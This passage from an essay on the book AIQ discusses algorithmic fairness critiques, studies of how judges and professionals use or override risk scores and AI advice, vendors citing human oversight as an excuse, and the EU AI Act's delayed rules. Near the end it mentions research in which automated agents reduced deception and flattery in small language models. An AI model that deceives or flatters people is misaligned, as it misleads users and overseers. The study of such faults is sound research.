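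In the open-weight models, Karvonen and Marks found patterns of internal activity that corresponded to race and gender, and neutralised them while the models were running. This brought the gaps in those models below 2.5% in every case, without any change to the training data. Outsiders cannot alter commercial models such as GPT-4o in this way.

### Would equal error rates be enough?

Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who co-wrote a textbook on algorithmic fairness, thinks the field's arguments about error rates are too narrow. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025), he asks readers to imagine that ProPublica had found no racial disparity. Judges would still be jailing people for crimes they had not yet committed, which some legal philosophers think is wrong whatever the error rates. In Broward County, about four in ten people with a medium or high score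 were not arrested again within two years, and equalising that figure between Black and white defendants would not help any of them.

Narayanan cites a survey in which Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of a crime and spending time in jail. Respondents thought even short periods in jail were very harmful. Stevenson and Mayson concluded that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify detention, and that no existing tool could identify people who posed such a risk. People who value liberty and safety differently could dispute this, but comparing groups cannot settle whether detention is justified, because that question concerns everyone the court detains.

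Narayanan's stronger example is hiring software. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but he knows of none that has let outsiders check whether its product can predict who will be good at a job. A program that picked applicants at random would tend to pass a bias audit, since it would select the same share of every group, so an employer who asks only about bias could buy software that doesn't work. One product that rates video interviews gave the same applicant a much higher score after journalists digitally added a bookshelf to the background.

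In other cases people mainly needed a way to object. The Dutch government used an automated system in the 2010s to accuse people of welfare fraud, often from flawed data and with no chance to appeal. The scandal brought down the prime minister and his cabinet. Narayanan argues that an appeals process is harder to win than a statistical adjustment because it requires paid staff, and companies and governments often buy software to save on staff.

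This criticism is persuasive about what fairness measures leave out, but the measures are still worth calculating. Narayanan and his co-authors themselves regard unequal error rates as a warning sign that something in the wider system may be discriminatory. Narayanan also credits public pressure over discrimination with some successes, such as British police changing a program that flagged too many people from poor neighbourhoods. Comparing Black and white patients with the same score also exposed an error in what the hospital program was predicting.

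The hardest cases Narayanan discusses involve no technical error. In 2016, Amazon offered free same-day delivery in neighbourhoods it said it had chosen for cost and efficiency. A Black resident's chance of living in one of these neighbourhoods was less than half that of a white resident. Narayanan suspects that the choice reflected segregation and income differences that Amazon did not create. Statisticians can define fairness in ways that require Amazon to correct all, some or none of this disparity, and he thinks the choice between those definitions belongs to democratic politics.

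## Are human judgement and data literacy enough?

At the end of *AIQ*, Polson and Scott call for experts and legal protections "in the right places", and for constant watchfulness over the biases and assumptions of algorithms. For important decisions, they want people to "combine artificial intelligence with human insight and human values". VentureBeat quotes another passage, in which they tell courts and legislatures to stop dismissing technical details as "gobbledygook" and ask citizens to learn the basics before joining the debate.

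Most of this depends on human oversight, a person's ability to check, correct or overrule a model's output. It also depends on data literacy, which means understanding data and probability well enough to question that output. Researchers have tested human oversight much more than data literacy, and many of the results are discouraging.

### The judge without a report card

Scott thinks human decisions get too little scrutiny. He told BreakerMag about a lunch with a Texas judge who never gets a report card showing which defendants he classified as high risk and what they went on to do. Scott guessed that the judge would bristle if he got one. Scott expects the scrutiny of algorithms to spread to human decisions, and he welcomes this because he sees "bias, and frankly buffoonery" in those decisions.

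He also described how experience can mislead an expert. His sister-in-law, an obstetrician, expects every birth to go wrong because she sees only the difficult ones. The midwives she works with see mostly easy births and expect things to go well. Both learn from an unrepresentative sample, as a badly trained model does.

Research on judges largely supports Scott. *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2021) describes a study from the late 1970s in which New Jersey judges wrote down how likely each of 960 defendants was to reoffend. Twenty years later, the correlation between their predictions and what happened was only about 0.2, where 0 means no relationship and 1 is perfect. Another study found that Louisiana judges gave sentences about 6% longer after the state university's football team suffered an upset loss. Researchers can easily test a program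 for this kind of inconsistency by giving it the same case twice, but a judge would remember the case.

Fair evaluation is difficult, however. If a judge jails a man until his trial, nobody can find out whether he would have committed a crime had he been released. Researchers see outcomes only for released defendants, much as the navy saw only the bombers that returned.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, dealt with this problem in a study of bail decisions, in which judges choose whether to release defendants before trial. They built an algorithm to predict whether defendants in New York City would fail to appear in court, the risk judges were supposed to consider under state law. They couldn't simply fill in the missing outcomes for detained defendants from those of released defendants with similar files, because a judge may have noticed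 something in the courtroom that wasn't in the file.

One of their solutions used the fact that some judges are much more lenient than others. In New York, release rates differed by nearly 25 percentage points between the most and least lenient fifths of judges. Cases reach judges more or less at random, so a lenient judge and a strict one see similar defendants. An invented example with 100 defendants each shows how this helps:

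| | Jailed | Released | Released defendants who offend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict judge | 20 | 80 | 14 |
| Lenient judge | 10 | 90 | 18 |
| Lenient judge, then algorithm | 20 | 80 | 11 |

In the last row, the algorithm picks the ten riskiest of the 90 people the lenient judge released, and seven of them turn out to be offenders. The researcher knows this because all 90 went free. The algorithm and the strict judge jail the same number of people, but the algorithm leaves fewer offenders at large.

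In one simulation, Kleinberg and colleagues found that an algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. Judges may also care about violence or racial disparities, but the researchers found that every category of crime could fall while racial disparities shrank.

This is strong evidence that judges predict badly, but weaker evidence about what would happen in a courtroom, because the simulation assumes that the algorithm's choices take effect. The comparison of lenient and strict judges also provides no evidence about defendants whom even the lenient judges jailed. And AIQ recommends that judges use an algorithm, not that an algorithm replace them.

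### What judges do with a risk score

In the early 2000s, Virginia's courts began giving judges risk scores to use alongside their own judgement when sentencing people for nonviolent felonies. The courts hoped to keep many low-risk offenders out of jail and prison, but judges still made the final decision. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) compared offenders who scored just below the cutoff, for whom the guidelines recommended an alternative to incarceration, with offenders just above it. The two groups were almost identical in risk, but those below the cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

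So the scores did influence judges. But fewer than half of the offenders whom the guidelines recommended for an alternative got one, and Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time.

Part of the explanation is that judges were lenient with young defendants. Age is one of the best predictors of crime, so young defendants tend to get high scores, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy. After judges began receiving the scores, young defendants' chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points relative to that of older defendants. If judges had fully followed the recommendations, it would have risen by 15 points.

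In showing this mercy, the judges combined a machine's prediction with a human value, as the book recommends, and gave up some of the crime reduction they could have achieved by following the prediction. It would be odd to call that a prediction error, and Stevenson and Doleac suspect that earlier studies overestimated judges' mistakes by overlooking aims like mercy. *AIQ*'s advice needs a further rule for cases where the prediction and the value conflict.

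Judges' discretion also contributed to racial disparities. These grew in the courts where scores seemed to influence judges most, partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges were more lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with Black defendants who had the same score.

The algorithm was also part of the problem. Even under ideal conditions, Stevenson and Doleac's own prediction tool explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending. In the published version of their study (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024), they still found no detectable gain in public safety or reduction in incarceration. They estimated that strictly following the recommendations would have reduced incarceration but lengthened sentences for young people.

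Overruling the algorithm looks harder to defend at bail hearings, where risk is supposed to matter more and mercy less. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. A court could use Scott's report card to find the other 10% and learn what they notice. Ludwig and Mullainathan point out that a judge often has information about a case that the algorithm lacks, so always following the algorithm may not be the best policy.

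Judges may also follow a recommendation for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2024) studied a system that gave bail judges recommendations in some cases but not others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 50%. Albright attributes this to reputational cover, because judges can point to the recommendation if a defendant they release commits a violent crime.

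### People who follow bad advice

Ideally, an overseer accepts good advice and rejects bad advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes an experiment on this in which the AI was right 75% of the time. The results, per 100 decisions, were:

| | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person followed the advice | 54.2 | 15.3 |
| Person overrode the advice | 20.8 | 9.7 |

People accepted most of the AI's bad advice, and when they overrode it, the advice was usually good. Even if every override of bad advice had led to the right answer, they would have been right only about 64% of the time, which is less often than if they had always followed its advice.

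The experiment also compared ways of displaying the advice. People overrode 43.8% of wrong advice with one display and 35.4% with another. But they accepted more of the correct advice with the second display, 77.4% compared with 67.8%. The richer displays made people more trusting without making them better at spotting errors.

Expertise only partly protects people from an AI's mistakes. Polson suggested in Chicago Booth Magazine's *How Can Humans Work With Artificial Intelligence?* that radiologists might be an example of people and machines working together, "at least for now". The medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced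 radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. The researchers had made up the suggestions and planted errors in 12 of the last 40, so the drop is not an estimate for any product in use. But it shows that a wrong suggestion can lead radiologists to misread a scan they would have read correctly alone.

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) tested whether human overseers catch discrimination in an AI's advice. They asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants for a job or loan. Some got advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, some from a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men, and others had no AI. The researchers told participants which kind they had, and warned users of the generic one that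 relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Participants followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one. Some may have had a financial reason, because the experiment paid them based on how well their chosen applicants performed. In later interviews and workshops, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias. Germans and Italians tended to prefer applicants from their own country, and a person who can overrule a fair program can act on that preference.

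European Commission researchers drew practical advice from this study in EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025). They want employers to say clearly when staff should override an AI, and to monitor the results. They also want decision-makers to see data on their own performance and possible biases, much like Scott's report card.

### The human as an excuse

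A company can also use human oversight to deflect criticism of its product. *The bait and switch behind AI risk prediction tools* argues that vendors sell these tools by promising to automate work, then point to the person in charge when the tools fail.

Toronto, for example, used an AI tool to predict when beaches were safe for swimming. Its developer claimed over 90% accuracy, but on most days when the water was unsafe, the beaches stayed open. Officials replied that a human always made the final decision, but did not say how often that human had overruled the tool.

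Epic, a large health software company, gave a similar defence of its program for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The program's inputs included whether a patient had received antibiotics, which often meant doctors had already diagnosed the sepsis. Epic still counted these cases as successes. When researchers found that the program performed far worse than advertised, Epic said hospitals did not use it on its own. But 88% of its alerts were false alarms, so the staff who were meant to make it safe had to spend time dismissing them.

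These cases show that a vendor's mention of human oversight is poor evidence of safety unless someone records what the overseers do, though they don't show that oversight is useless. If hospital staff never override their software, the software may be excellent, or the staff may have stopped checking it.

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" systems, including many that employers, lenders and police use. Article 10 requires their data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. Article 14 requires them to be designed so that people can oversee them and override their output, and it mentions the danger of relying on them too much. This covers much of what Polson and Scott ask for, but Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment suggests that warning overseers is not enough.

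Most of these duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in summer 2026, according to Out-Law's *Rules on 'high-risk' AI to be delayed under EU 'omnibus' deal*, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. Lawmakers wanted companies to have technical standards and guidelines before having to comply. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies against treating the delay as a general pause in regulation.

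The amendment also makes it easier to compare error rates between ethnic groups. Developers need to know who belongs to which group to do this, and European privacy law restricts the use of such information. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendment extends the legal basis for processing data to detect bias.

### What data literacy can settle

Rinehart doubts that education can do as much as Polson and Scott hope. He thinks *AIQ* reflects a Silicon Valley theory that people fear technology because they don't understand it. He points out that most people don't know how a television works either, but they aren't afraid of it. In his view, the worry about AI is about dignity and control, especially the prospect that people will increasingly work in the service of machines. A warehouse worker could understand how a program sets her schedule and still object to taking orders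 from it.

Polson and Scott have a reasonable reply in their own text. They told readers at the start that they did not know whether AI would eliminate jobs or who would own the future. They wanted people to be able to discuss such questions "in a balanced way". So they were offering a way into the debate, and Rinehart is partly faulting them for not settling it. Literacy can be useful even when it doesn't produce agreement. Both sides of the COMPAS dispute could calculate error rates, and the mathematics helped to show that they disagreed about which errors mattered.

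But some of the book's reassurances depended on politics. It claimed there was no evidence of AI enabling surveillance or tyranny, and VentureBeat's 2019 review of the paperback pointed out that this was already out of date. By then, reports had shown China using facial recognition to track hundreds of thousands of Uighurs, a mostly Muslim minority, and American police using the technology without regulation. Learning from *AIQ* how a computer recognises images would not have helped a reader predict this, because it depended on what governments wanted and what the law allowed.

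It is still unclear whether literacy makes people better overseers. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people were less willing to admit ignorance after receiving AI advice, even when the advice was wrong and they had an incentive to be accurate. The researchers chose questions that the AI would almost always get wrong, and they left for future work the question of whether teaching people how language models fail would help.

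People's attitudes to AI can also affect how well they check it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggested labels for data. They were less likely to fix its mistakes if fixing them took extra effort, or if they had a more favourable view of AI. Polson and Scott hoped readers would finish the book sharing their optimism. If readers take in the optimism more than the lessons about bad data, some could become worse at checking AI.

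### Can a machine question its own assumptions?

Polson and Scott argue for keeping people in charge partly because of what they thought machines could not do. Their claim that smart machines are smart only in their own domains is already out of date because of language models.

Polson and Scott also wrote that no algorithm yet invented could "propose, test, and justify its own assumptions". This was true of the systems in the book. Google Flu Trends could not check whether a search for flu medicine still meant what it used to mean.

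By 2026, AI agents were doing a good deal of proposing and testing ideas. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had agents at the AI company Anthropic look for ways to reduce ten measurable faults in small language models, including deception and flattery. The agents succeeded, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. An agent doing this work has to guess what will fix a fault, test the guess and drop it if the measurements are bad.

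Agents are weaker at judging which ideas are worth trying. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked them to choose the better one in each. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for humans. When Sarah Wang repeated the test that November, two newer models scored near chance and a third scored below it.

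The difference may be that the agents fixing faults could measure whether an idea had worked, while a proposal has no results yet. This also matters for the hospital program that predicted cost. An agent could probably test how accurately the program predicted each patient's bills, but deciding whether the hospital should predict bills at all is closer to the kind of judgement that the models did poorly and on which even the human experts often disagreed.
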